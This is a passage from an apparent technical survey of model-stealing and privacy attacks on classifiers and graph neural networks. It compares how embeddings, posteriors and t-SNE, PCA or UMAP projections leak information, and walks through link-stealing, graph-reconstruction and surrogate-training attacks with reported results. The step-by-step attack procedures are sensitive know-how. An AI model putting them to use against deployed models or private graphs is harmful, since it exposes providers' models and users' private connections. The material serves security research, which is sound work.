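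A t-SNE plot cannot show extreme outliers. Since each point's neighbour probabilities sum to one, even a point far from everything has a share of at least 1/(2*n*) in *P*. It can have that share on the plot only if it lies reasonably close to the others. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large plot, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or about 3.3 units if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudsters, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else.

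### When clusters reappear

Despite all this, t-SNE plots often do show real groups. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, explained why by studying the start of the optimisation, when the software temporarily multiplies every *p*<sub>ij</sub> by a constant α, commonly 12. This trick, early exaggeration, strengthens the attraction between neighbours. They proved that a cluster of well-connected points then shrinks exponentially fast on the plot, until its diameter is at most

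$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other clusters}} p_{ij}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where *h* is the size of each step and *c* is a constant. The less neighbour probability crosses between clusters, the tighter the clumps. Common settings satisfy the conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that different clumps end up in different places, but Linderman and Steinerberger argue that from a random start two of them are extremely unlikely to share a centre.

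The theorem is compatible with the impostors because it defines a cluster by the entries of *P*. The embeddings at distances 1 and 3 have the same *P* as those at distances 9.59 and 10, so the theorem treats them as equally well clustered. A reader who sees two clumps in the plot can reasonably infer that there were two groups of mutual neighbours, but not that the groups were far apart.

The guarantee also covers only the first phase, and the software then runs hundreds more steps without exaggeration. In Linderman and Steinerberger's test on handwritten digits, the first phase did nearly all the clustering and the second only rearranged the clusters. But Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found that the plots changed considerably in the second phase on artificial high-dimensional data. They also proved that for certain large sets of random points on a high-dimensional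 sphere, nearly all of the points fall in a tiny ball in the plot with the lowest loss. Real plots may look better because the software stops at a local minimum.

No method can fully preserve neighbourhoods in a plot. Li and Mossel show that mapping many random points from such a sphere to a plane puts almost every point very close to another that was originally far away.

### Training a surrogate on a plot

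An adversary who receives a t-SNE plot learns roughly which of their queries have similar embeddings in the target model. A good classifier's embeddings usually separate the classes, so the clumps in the plot often correspond to classes. The clumps are unlabeled, so the adversary needs some ground-truth labels (correct classes known independently of the target) to tell which class each clump represents.

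Distances between clumps, their relative tightness and the directions of the axes are much less useful. Even an adversary who somehow recovered *P* exactly could work out only the differences between squared distances, in units of the unknown widths. From the ratio *e*<sup>8</sup> in the example, the adversary could tell that the two squared distances differ by 8 such units, but not whether they were 1 and 9 or 92 and 100.

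t-SNE adjusts the coordinates directly instead of learning a rule that computes them from an input's features, so it provides no way to place a new input. Van der Maaten and Hinton remark that visualisation aims to show the structure of the data at hand, not to generalise to new data. The obvious way to train a surrogate is to make it predict each query's position from its features, using squared error. The surrogate then has to learn a rule that the target doesn't have, because the adversary wants to use it on inputs that were not in the plot.

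t-SNE projections of separate batches are hard to combine because t-SNE's loss depends only on distances between points on the plot. As Li and Mossel point out, a rotated or mirrored plot is therefore exactly as good as the original. Suppose one batch puts photographs of foxes around (3, 1), and the next has the same layout rotated by 180 degrees, with foxes around (−3, −1). A surrogate trained on both with squared error would do best by predicting (0, 0) for every photograph, whether it shows a fox, a cat or a dog.

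The adversary could include the same few inputs in every batch and rotate the plots until these line up. That would fix the orientation, but not clumps that had changed places or merged, and the single-point experiment suggests how much the rest of a batch can affect the plot. The adversary could also ignore the coordinates and use a contrastive loss, like those for embeddings, to train the surrogate to give similar outputs to inputs that are close together on the same plot. Closeness doesn't depend on orientation, so the surrogate could learn from many batches, but it would also learn from any false neighbours in them.

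The simplest way for an adversary to collect t-SNE coordinates is to send all the queries in one large batch. The projection gives two numbers per query, so 1,000 queries give 2,000 numbers, whereas embeddings of 256 numbers would give 256,000. If the adversary trains a surrogate on the coordinates with squared error, the largest errors come from the gaps between clumps, because two nearly identical inputs on either side of a class boundary may be far apart on the plot. The size of those gaps is mostly a product of the t-SNE algorithm. This may not matter much to an adversary who only wants to predict classes, because putting an input in the right clump is enough. Shen and colleagues tested how accurate surrogates trained on t-SNE coordinates of graph nodes can be.

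### Fixed axes and neighbour graphs

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is an older way to make a two-dimensional plot. It finds the two perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most, and reports each embedding's position along them:

$$y = V(h-m)$$

where the two rows of *V* are the directions and *m* is the average embedding. If the provider computes *V* and *m* once and keeps them, every response uses the same axes, whatever else is in the batch. The adversary can add today's responses to last month's, and the surrogate has a real rule to learn.

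For a linear encoder with 1,000 features, an adversary can recover the rule that maps inputs to two PCA coordinates exactly from 1,001 suitable queries. The rule consists of 2,002 numbers, as many as for the three-class posteriors in the earlier example. But the posterior's two directions separate the classes, while PCA picks the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may have little to do with the classes. Li and Mossel give an example of ten equally distant clusters in ten dimensions, which t-SNE separates and PCA does not. PCA coordinates are therefore easier to learn from because their axes are fixed, but a t-SNE plot can reveal more about the classes.

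If the provider recomputes PCA for every batch, the axes shift with the data. Their signs are also arbitrary, so a plot may be mirrored. *Decoy (2026)*, a study of data-hiding methods, tries both orientations when it attacks PCA directions. These ambiguities are much milder than t-SNE's. PCA also shows outliers, and in Bergam and colleagues' sample it separated most of the fraudsters from the other users.

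*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair (2026)* measured how strongly single axes of PCA, t-SNE and UMAP projections correlated with people's ages, which the methods had not received. On survey data from five countries, no correlation was above 0.34. The plots could still reveal age, because a correlation with one axis misses anything that depends on both axes or forms separate clumps. The study also notes that PCA keeps linear signals but spreads them over its components.

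UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is closer to t-SNE. It finds each point's *k* nearest neighbours, gives each neighbour a weight that falls with distance, and arranges the plot by pulling neighbours together and pushing randomly chosen points apart. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) showed that this sampling makes the repulsion far weaker than UMAP's published formula implies. With 10,000 points, 30 neighbours and five random points per step, the repulsion's typical weight is about 0.0025 instead of nearly 1.

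UMAP reproduces only which points are nearest neighbours and largely ignores how near they are. When Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the weights between neighbours in a data set of worm cells, so that the nearest counted least, the plot looked much the same. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points that already formed a broad ring on a plane, starting the optimisation from the correct layout. UMAP kept the ring but narrowed its band almost to a line.

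UMAP isn't exactly invariant to added distance, as t-SNE is. In Bergam and colleagues' test with the impostor cells, the clusters looked similar but moved to different positions. Qiao, Ma and Fan (2025), in *Federated t-SNE and UMAP for Distributed Data Visualization*, mention a parametric version of UMAP that can place new data without retraining. A provider who used it would return a fixed function of each input, so there would be no problem combining batches.

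### Recovering inputs from projections

Researchers have also tested whether someone can reconstruct the original data from a projection. These tests indicate how much detail a projection retains, but they don't directly measure model theft, because an adversary copying a model chose the queries and already has them.

Lumbut and Ponnoprat (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack*, tested two-dimensional outputs of six methods on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Their adversary sees the whole plot and knows every picture behind it except one, as well as the method used. The attack works as follows:

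1. The adversary takes a similar public picture and puts it in the place of the missing one.
2. They run the projection method on the completed set and record all the coordinates.
3. They repeat this with many public pictures, and train a network to predict the substituted picture from the coordinates.
4. They give the network the real plot, and it returns a guess at the missing picture.

The attack worked against PCA and Isomap, which always give the same output for the same data. It failed against t-SNE, UMAP and two other methods that start from random values. Lumbut and Ponnoprat admit that such a well-informed adversary is unrealistic, but they wanted a severe test.

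The network may have failed even where the projection kept information about the missing picture. Sparse random projection, one of the four resistant methods, multiplies the data by a random matrix. An adversary who knows at least as many pictures as there are pixels can normally solve for that matrix from the pictures' coordinates. The adversary then has two linear equations about the missing picture, as many as a known pair of PCA axes would give. The network failed on this method because each training example came from a different random matrix. Random starts may have caused the same problem with t-SNE, so the experiment can't show whether t-SNE discarded the information or the network failed because the layout was unfamiliar.

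*Decoy* suggests that an unknown orientation is weak protection by itself. It used PCA and the range of the original values to attack data that the owner had secretly rotated. The attack's error was 0.61 times that of always guessing the middle of the range, because rotation leaves the variation in the data intact. If t-SNE plots are hard to invert, the reason is probably their distorted distances more than their unknown rotation.

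A test from May 2026 used more dimensions and a less informed adversary. Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis*, considered organisations that pool reduced versions of their data. They supposed that 300 original pictures had leaked along with their reduced versions, all from three of the ten classes, and trained reconstruction methods on those pairs. They then reconstructed pictures from the other seven classes, and a separate classifier judged whether each result belonged to the right class. The table shows how often it did for the best of three attacks, with kernel PCA as a nonlinear variant of PCA:

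| Method | Digits, 4 numbers | Digits, 64 numbers | Clothing, 4 numbers | Clothing, 16 numbers | Clothing, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 26.7% | 83.4% | 21.1% | 55.7% | 68.7% |
| Kernel PCA | 18.8% | 68.4% | 14.2% | 32.6% | 45.4% |
| UMAP | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 22.0% | 18.9% |

The seven classes were equally common, so an attack whose results all looked like one of them would score 14.3%. Attacks on UMAP scored close to that even with 64 numbers per picture. Attacks on PCA scored much higher, but only when PCA returned many more numbers per picture than the two in a plot. They did poorly with four, and Suetake and colleagues didn't test two. The training pairs covered only three classes, and an adversary who can query a model might do better because they can choose pictures of every kind.

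Suetake and colleagues also combined the reduced pictures from ten organisations and used them for classification. With four numbers per picture, a classifier recognised 45.7% of digits from UMAP outputs and 39.4% from PCA outputs, although the UMAP reconstructions were no better than guessing. On clothing, UMAP reached 52.7% and PCA 57.3%. A nonlinear projection can therefore hide what an input looked like and still reveal much about its class, which is the information an adversary needs to copy a model.

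## How the connections of a graph show in its outputs

A GNN mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. Connected nodes therefore share some of their inputs, and their outputs tend to be more alike than those of unconnected nodes. An adversary can use this similarity to guess which nodes are connected.

### Averaging over neighbours

Suppose four nodes form a chain, A–B–C–D, and have one feature each: 0, 12, 6 and 18. In one round of averaging, each node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. A gets the mean of 0 and 12, which is 6, and B gets the mean of 0, 12 and 6, which is also 6. C and D both get 12. A second round turns these values into 6, 8, 10 and 12. The table shows how far apart each pair is:

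| Pair | Linked | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C | yes | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C, D | yes | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C | no | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B, D | no | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A, D | no | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Before any averaging, linked and unlinked pairs are both 10 apart on average. After one round, linked pairs are 2 apart on average and unlinked pairs are 6 apart. However, B and C, which are linked, are still as far apart as A and C, which are not linked but share B as a neighbour. After two rounds, every linked pair is closer than every unlinked pair. Many more rounds would bring all four values close to 9, leaving little difference to measure.

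Researchers usually score link guessing by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the AUC is 0.44 before averaging, 0.83 after one round and 1 after two.

Real GNNs also apply learned weights, as GraphSAGE does. The graph convolutional network (GCN), another common design, replaces GraphSAGE's mean with a weighted sum:

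$$h_u^{k+1} = \sigma\left(\sum_{v \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{W^{k} h_v^{k}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right)$$

where *d*<sub>u</sub> is the number of *u*'s neighbours plus one. The resemblance between linked nodes passes from their embeddings to their posteriors, because the head applies the same function to every node. It should also reach a t-SNE plot, which tends to keep near neighbours together.

### Training graph, query graph and rule

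The word "structure" can refer to the training graph, the query graph or the model's rule. The training graph holds the provider's private links. The query graph holds the links an adversary submits with their own nodes. The rule is how the model turns features and links into outputs, for example by taking the mean over a node and its neighbours. A surrogate has to learn the rule, since only the rule is the model's behaviour.

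An adversary who submits the chain and receives 6, 6, 12 and 12 learns nothing about the links, which they supplied, but learns a lot about the rule. If the provider holds the chain and the adversary sends only the nodes' names, the same four numbers are evidence about private links. (An adversary who has nodes but no links must first rebuild a query graph.)

A model's outputs can reveal a graph's links even when the model is untrained. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, guessed links from the cosine between two nodes' embeddings. For a two-layer GCN on Cora, a network of papers linked by citations, the guesses had an AUC of 0.978 after training and 0.998 with random weights. The untrained model had no useful behaviour to copy, and its outputs revealed the links only because a GCN averages features across linked nodes.

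Tests of what a model has learned must therefore control the query graph. *Lethe* (2026) evaluates methods for removing the influence of deleted links from a trained model. It runs the model on a graph without those links, because leaving them in would raise the scores regardless of what the model had learned.

### Stealing links from posteriors

He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, introduced an attack that infers which nodes are linked in the training graph. They studied transductive models, where a customer submits a node's identifier and the provider computes the posterior from a graph it already holds. In the simplest version, the adversary has only the posteriors and guesses that two nodes are linked if their posteriors are similar enough. With correlation as the measure of similarity, the attack's AUC was 0.959 on Citeseer, another citation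 network, but only 0.635 on a chemical data set called ENZYMES. The worst of the eight similarity measures scored 0.801 on Citeseer.

The adversary might also have the nodes' features, some of the training links, or a separate "shadow" data set to practise the attack on. He et al. tested all eight combinations. Knowing half of the links helped most, raising the AUC to 0.973 on Citeseer and 0.882 on ENZYMES. Most of the attacks beat conventional link prediction, which used statistics such as the number of neighbours two nodes share.

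Features alone were a stronger baseline, with an AUC of 0.878 on Citeseer. On six of the eight data sets, comparing two nodes' features worked better than comparing their posteriors.

Even with a high AUC, an adversary may not be able to reconstruct the graph accurately. He and colleagues took equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs of Citeseer papers and sorted them into two clusters by similarity. They found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of the pairs they marked as linked were linked. But the full Citeseer graph has about 3,300 papers and 4,700 links, so about 5.5 million pairs are unlinked. At the same error rates, the adversary would find nearly all the links along with about 1.5 million false ones. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false links but miss more real ones.

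Comparing posteriors is still a standard test, and *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it on GNNs combined with language models. *DM4Steal* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model to generate the graph from what the adversary knows, partly because the simpler comparison attack is unstable when its similarity threshold is badly chosen.

### When the adversary supplies the neighbours

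Customers of an inductive model supply each node's neighborhood themselves, so the provider no longer uses the private links to compute the output. Wu, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether an adversary could still find links in the training graph in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*.

Their adversary knows the features of the training nodes and submits each node once. They can send it alone, with its direct neighbours, or with neighbours up to two steps away, but always without the link in question. They also have a shadow data set from the same source. They train their own GNN on it, and then train a classifier to recognise links from pairs of posteriors. The table gives the AUC against a GraphSAGE model when the adversary sends each node alone:

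| Data set | Features only | Posteriors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP (citations) | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
| Photo (Amazon purchases) | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| CS (Amazon purchases) | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM (social network) | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

Posteriors gave better results than features on four of the six data sets, and adding posteriors to features helped on all six. Sending direct neighbours as well changed the posterior-only scores by −0.01 to 0.04. On the two Amazon networks, an adversary who knew the neighbours could do better without the model, since neighbour statistics alone gave an AUC of 0.93.

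When the adversary sends a node alone, the training graph can affect the response only through the learned weights. The attack can work even if the weights don't store individual links, because a trained classifier gives nodes of the same class similar posteriors, and papers in citation networks tend to cite others in their own field. Consistent with this explanation, when the model returned only labels, the attack's performance fell by at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and hardly changed on the other data sets, so the posteriors must have revealed little about links beyond each node's class.

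Wu, He and colleagues also found links between nodes with dissimilar features, which the features-only baseline missed. They suspect the model had memorised these links in training. But they compared training links with unlinked pairs, not with real links absent from training, so the experiment can't distinguish memorised links from ones that the model's general rule would suggest.

An earlier attack, LinkTeller, tests for links more directly than this one. The adversary changes one node's features and checks which predictions change. In the chain, raising A's feature from 0 to 6 changes the values of A and B after one round, but not those of C or D. LinkTeller works only if the provider holds the links and answers repeated queries about the same nodes.

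### What one vector reveals about a whole graph

Some GNNs classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by combining all the node embeddings into one vector. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured what this vector reveals about the graph. The adversary sees the vector and has a collection of other graphs, which come from the same source in the main tests. It can also obtain the target model's embeddings of those graphs.

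In the first attack, the adversary trains a classifier to predict properties of a graph, such as its number of nodes, from its embedding. On DD, a set of protein graphs, the classifier was right 90.4% of the time about whether a graph's number of nodes fell in the lower or upper half of the range. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and guessing from the average of the adversary's own graphs was right 54.1% of the time.

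The second attack tests whether the graph contains a particular fragment, such as part of a molecule. The adversary trains a network to embed the fragment and compare the result with the stolen vector. On DD, the AUC was 0.982 when the fragment contained 80% of the graph's nodes and 0.821 when it contained 20%. At 20%, a baseline that embedded the fragment with the target model scored 0.515.

To rebuild a graph, the adversary trains one network to compress graphs into vectors and another to turn the vectors back into graphs. The adversary then adjusts the second network to fit the target model's embeddings and gives it the stolen vector. On a structural similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the rebuilt graphs averaged 0.79 to 0.88 for molecules from the AIDS data set and 0.65 to 0.70 for the ENZYMES data set. Zhang and colleagues give no baseline for these scores. They also report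 a similarity of 0.999 for how often neighbours in the AIDS molecules link to one another, but molecules rarely contain triangles, so almost any plausible molecule would score well. The method works only on graphs with tens of nodes, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

The attacked graphs were not in the model's training data, so these attacks expose the graph that someone submitted as a query. An adversary who embeds their own graphs gains nothing from the attacks.

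### Where the trace weakens

Nodes can be similar without being linked, and in some networks most links join nodes of different classes. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, compared how well different kinds of information about a two-layer GCN's training graph reveal its links. Texas and Cornell are small networks of linked web pages:

| | Cora | Citeseer | Texas | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
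| Links within a class | 81% | 74% | 13% | 9% |
| AUC from features | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| AUC from embeddings | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| AUC from posteriors | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.270 | 0.316 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that linked pages had less similar outputs than unlinked ones. An adversary who knew that neighbours tended to differ could reverse the ranking and turn an AUC of 0.27 into 0.73. Zhou and colleagues use a similar idea in their attack, which favours links between nodes of different classes on graphs where neighbours tend to differ. Their attack also requires the model's weights, because the adversary proposes a graph, runs the model on it, and adjusts the links until the outputs match the ones they have seen.

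The posterior score for Citeseer is well below the 0.959 that He and colleagues reported for the same kind of model. Zhou and colleagues scored each pair by the dot product of its posteriors rather than their correlation, which may explain much of the gap.

An adversary can sometimes infer links even when neighbours are dissimilar. On two networks called Squirrel and Actor, Wu, Fang and colleagues got AUCs of 0.462 and 0.447 from features, but 0.794 and 0.785 from a trained GCN's embeddings.

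Suppose each node in the chain has hundreds of independent random features instead of one, so that any two nodes' feature vectors are nearly at right angles. After one round, A's vector is the average of A's and B's original vectors, and B's is the average of A's, B's and C's. The cosine between them is about 0.82. It is about 0.67 and 0.82 for the other linked pairs, and about 0.41, 0.41 and 0 for the unlinked pairs. The adversary can therefore pick out every link, even though linked nodes had unrelated features before the averaging.

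Wu, Fang and colleagues prove that in large, sparse random graphs with enough features, there is a similarity threshold that every linked pair meets, and the share of unlinked pairs that also meet it shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. With few features, unrelated vectors can point in similar directions by chance, and the proof no longer holds. Links may have been so much harder to find in Texas and Cornell because these graphs have only 183 nodes each and Zhou and colleagues used 16 numbers per hidden layer, compared with the 128 used by Wu, Fang and colleagues.

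Dense graphs are harder to attack. If each node links to a large share of its group, the model averages over much the same nodes for every member, so their embeddings are similar. The adversary can then tell that two nodes belong to the same group, but not whether they are linked.

### Links from a plot

No published study appears to have recovered links from two-dimensional plots alone. The claim that a t-SNE plot reveals links is an inference from how t-SNE keeps similar embeddings together. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) comes closest, but it uses t-SNE plots to infer information about the model that produced them. *SMAP* (2020), a method for plotting data from several owners together, excludes the exposure of relationships between points from its security analysis because t-SNE is meant to show them.

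A t-SNE plot would probably give an adversary a list of candidate links. Cora has 2,708 papers with about four links each. Even if t-SNE kept each paper's 30 nearest embeddings around it, and these included every paper it was linked to, only about one in eight of them would be linked to it. For papers picked at random, the rate would be about one in 700.

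## The three responses compared on graph neural networks

The experiments described so far used different models, data and query budgets, so it is hard to rank the responses from their results. Shen and colleagues compared the responses more directly by copying the same graph neural networks from embeddings, class probabilities and t-SNE projections, with the same queries and training method each time.

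### Six scenarios on six graphs

The adversary can query the target model but doesn't know its architecture, weights or training graph. They have their own query graph, whose nodes come from the same data set as the target's training nodes. They submit each node with its surrounding subgraph, and the target returns an embedding, a t-SNE projection or class probabilities.

Shen and colleagues also varied whether the adversary knows the links between the query nodes, which makes six scenarios. An adversary copying a fraud detector might have a full record of the accounts and the payments between them. One who collects profiles from a social network that hides its users' connections has the nodes' features but no links.

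The experiments used six public data sets. DBLP, Pubmed and Citeseer are citation networks. ACM links papers that share an author, Coauthor links researchers who have worked together, and Amazon links products that customers bought together. The smallest graph has 3,025 nodes and the largest 34,493.

Shen and colleagues trained each target on a random 20% of the nodes, gave the adversary another 30%, and kept the remaining 50% for testing. On Pubmed, these shares are about 3,900, 5,900 and 9,900 nodes. The adversary therefore had 1.5 times as many nodes as the target's owner, an advantage few real adversaries could expect.

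The target models used three designs, which differ in how they combine a node with its neighbours. GraphSAGE takes the mean, which was 5 in the earlier example of a node with the value 2 and neighbours with 5 and 8. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the values to get 15, or slightly more or less depending on a learned weight for the node itself, so its output also reflects the number of neighbours. A graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Shen and colleagues tested all nine pairings of target and surrogate designs and ran every experiment five times.

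### One attack for every response

All three designs are versions of one rule:

$$h_v^{l} = \Phi(v)\,h_v^{l-1} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Psi(u)\,\frac{h_u^{l-1}}{\eta}$$

Here Φ and Ψ are weights for the node and its neighbours, and η is a scaling factor. Shen and colleagues reasoned that a surrogate of one design could therefore imitate a target of another. They also treated every response as a plain vector, whatever its numbers meant, so a single attack covers all three:

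1. The adversary submits the query graph and collects one vector per node. An embedding has 64, 128 or 256 numbers, a posterior three to eight, and a projection two.
2. They train a two-layer GNN to predict each node's vector from the query graph. Its output has the same length as the response.
3. They freeze the GNN.
4. They train a small classifier on the GNN's outputs, using ground-truth labels for the query nodes.
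5. They join the two parts to make the surrogate.

If *r*<sub>v</sub> is the target's response for node *v* and *s*<sub>v</sub> is the surrogate's output, the loss in step 2 is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\lVert s_v - r_v\rVert.$$

Shen and colleagues call this loss root-mean-square error, although their formula averages the distances rather than their squares. Like the squared-error losses used on image encoders, it compares each node's output only with the response for the same node.

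Using one method for all three responses makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't get the most out of each. A surrogate trained on posteriors could simply pick the class with the highest probability, and cross-entropy would be a more common loss. With projections, the classifier in step 4 gets only two numbers per node. On the other hand, the target projected the whole query graph at once, so the adversary didn't have to combine plots from separate batches.

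### Accuracy and fidelity

On Pubmed, the GIN target was 92.4% accurate. GraphSAGE surrogates reached 87.7% from its embeddings, 87.5% from its posteriors and 82.3% from its projections. The table gives results for all six data sets with GraphSAGE surrogates, averaged over the three target designs. Each of the last three columns shows accuracy and then fidelity:

| Data set | Classes | Target accuracy | Embeddings | Posteriors | Projections |
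|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 3 | 93.4% | 88.9 / 90.1% | 90.3 / 91.7% | 88.6 / 90.2% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 91.3% | 87.8 / 91.7% | 87.2 / 90.8% | 80.3 / 82.2% |
| DBLP | 4 | 85.6% | 79.4 / 84.3% | 78.9 / 83.7% | 69.8 / 72.2% |
| Coauthor | 5 | 95.8% | 94.2 / 95.2% | 94.7 / 95.9% | 83.1 / 83.7% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 91.3% | 85.5 / 87.4% | 84.9 / 86.7% | 69.2 / 68.1% |
| Amazon | 8 | 91.5% | 90.7 / 90.2% | 87.8 / 87.5% | 71.1 / 71.4% |
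| Average | | 91.5% | 87.7 / 89.8% | 87.3 / 89.4% | 77.0 / 78.0% |

Embeddings and posteriors were almost equally useful. Embeddings gave the more accurate surrogate in ten of the 18 combinations of data set and target design, and posteriors did in six, with two ties. Their average accuracies are identical excluding the GIN target on Amazon, where surrogates reached 89.0% from embeddings and 81.1% from posteriors. The averages were also equal for the other surrogate designs, at 87.7% for GIN surrogates and 85.8% for GAT surrogates.

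In Sha and colleagues' image experiments, embeddings clearly outperformed posteriors, but the queries came from a different data set than the target's training data. In the graph experiments, the queries came from the same data set as the training data and the test used the target's own classes, so the information that posteriors leave out was less likely to matter.

Projections were about ten points behind on average, but the gap varied widely between data sets. On Citeseer, the surrogates were about 22 points less accurate than their targets, while on ACM the loss was only about five points. For the GAT target on ACM, a GraphSAGE surrogate was even more accurate with projections (88.7%) than with embeddings (87.4%). This was probably specific to GraphSAGE, because embeddings did better by 8.5 points with a GIN surrogate and by 3.1 points with a GAT surrogate.

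Projections also gave less consistent results. On Pubmed, the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 to 4.6 points for projections and at most 0.4 for the other responses. t-SNE's random starting positions may be part of the reason.

Knowing the target's design would have helped the adversary very little. When the adversary copied from embeddings, of the three surrogate designs, the one matching the target's did best only for GraphSAGE targets, and only by 0.2 points.

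In most rows, fidelity is higher than accuracy, which is possible only if the surrogate repeats some of the target's mistakes. For example, the surrogate trained on embeddings from Pubmed's GIN target classified 87.7% of the test nodes correctly and agreed with the target on 90.6%, so both models must have made the same mistake on at least 2.9% of the nodes, or 38% of the target's mistakes. Some of that agreement would occur without copying, because some nodes are hard for any classifier.

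Shen and colleagues found that accuracy and fidelity were strongly correlated (coefficients between 0.957 and 0.988). They suggest that an adversary doing reconnaissance, who can't measure fidelity without further queries, should aim for accuracy instead. Aiming for accuracy doesn't always work. On Amazon, the surrogate trained on the GIN target's embeddings was more accurate than the target (89.0% against 85.6%) but agreed with it on only 84.6% of the nodes.

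The adversary could also manage with far fewer queries. On Pubmed, surrogates trained on a GraphSAGE target's embeddings reached 83.9% accuracy with 3% of the data set's nodes (about 590), about three points below the 87.0% they reached with 27% (about 5,300).

### Rebuilding the query graph

An adversary without links has to invent some before querying the target, because a GNN needs each node's neighbours. Shen and colleagues used IDGL, a method that Chen, Wu and Zaki published in 2020. It works as follows:

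1. The adversary links each query node to the 24 others with the most similar features.
2. They train a GraphSAGE model on this graph to predict the nodes' ground-truth labels.
3. They compare the embeddings from that model and revise the graph so that it links nodes with similar embeddings.
4. They repeat the training and the revision, while a penalty keeps the graph from becoming too dense, too fragmented or too uneven.
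5. They keep only the links with a similarity score above 0.99.

The similarity score is a cosine with learned weights. Two nodes with the features (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first feature predicts the class better and training gives it three times the weight, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. IDGL uses eight such sets of weights.

All of this takes place on the adversary's own computer. The adversary then submits the nodes with their invented links, and the rest of the attack is unchanged. The table shows averages for GraphSAGE surrogates:

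| Response | Accuracy, links known | Accuracy, links missing | Fidelity, links known | Fidelity, links missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 87.7% | 87.3% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Posteriors | 87.3% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Projections | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The adversary did almost as well without the links, and sometimes better. On Coauthor, surrogates trained on the GIN target's posteriors improved from 94.2% to 95.5%. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because real graphs contain noisy or incomplete links, whereas IDGL chooses links that suit the classification task. IDGL can do this because the adversary in the "missing graph" setting lacks the links but still has the correct classes of the query nodes.

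Amazon was an exception. For its GIN target, accuracy from embeddings fell from 89.0% to 74.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points across runs.

A surrogate has to learn the target's rule, not a particular set of links, so the invented links can differ from the real ones as long as they are sensible. Shen and colleagues compared IDGL with two simpler ways of inventing links on Citeseer, using embeddings from a GAT target. The surrogate reached 87.9% with IDGL, 73.7% with links between nodes with similar features, and 41.1% with random links. Random links mix each paper with papers from other fields, which blurs the classes. The feature-based links might have done better in a sparser graph, since theirs averaged 24 links per node and the real one has about 2.5.

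### Overlapping test data

In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues report a flaw in the official code for the only other attack on inductive GNNs they knew of, by Shen and colleagues. The code drew the test nodes from the whole data set, so some of them were also in the target's training set or the adversary's query graph. If the draw was uniform, about 20% of the test nodes had been used to train the target and another 30% to train the surrogate.

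Podhajski and colleagues reran the experiments with three separate sets of nodes. The targets' average accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 91.5% in the original experiments. The original overlap between training and test nodes probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On DBLP, the GIN target's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 77.2%. A 20% overlap would have raised the lower figure only to 81.8%, even if the target had correctly classified every test node it had trained on. The rerun also used hidden layers half as wide, which may have contributed.

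The responses ranked in almost the same order when the original attack used separate data. The surrogates' average accuracy was 84.3% from embeddings, 84.1% from posteriors and 75.6% from projections. So the flaw inflated the published accuracies, but it didn't create the gap between projections and the other responses.

### Training the surrogate to tell nodes apart

Podhajski and colleagues then replaced the loss. Theirs is contrastive, like the losses that worked well on image encoders. A small extra network first converts the target's response and the surrogate's output for each node into vectors *t*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> of 128 numbers. The loss for node *i* is

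$$\ell_i(t,s) = -\log\frac{e^{c(t_i,s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{c(t_i,s_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{c(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

where *c* is the cosine between two vectors and the temperature τ is 1. This is a form of InfoNCE with a second sum in the denominator, which, like Cont-Steal's extra term, penalises the surrogate for giving different nodes similar outputs. Podhajski and colleagues also compute the loss with *t* and *s* exchanged and average the two.

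The second change is to the surrogate's input. The adversary queries the target with the original graph, but trains the surrogate to produce a matching output from an altered copy. Liu and colleagues used the same technique on image encoders to reduce the number of queries.

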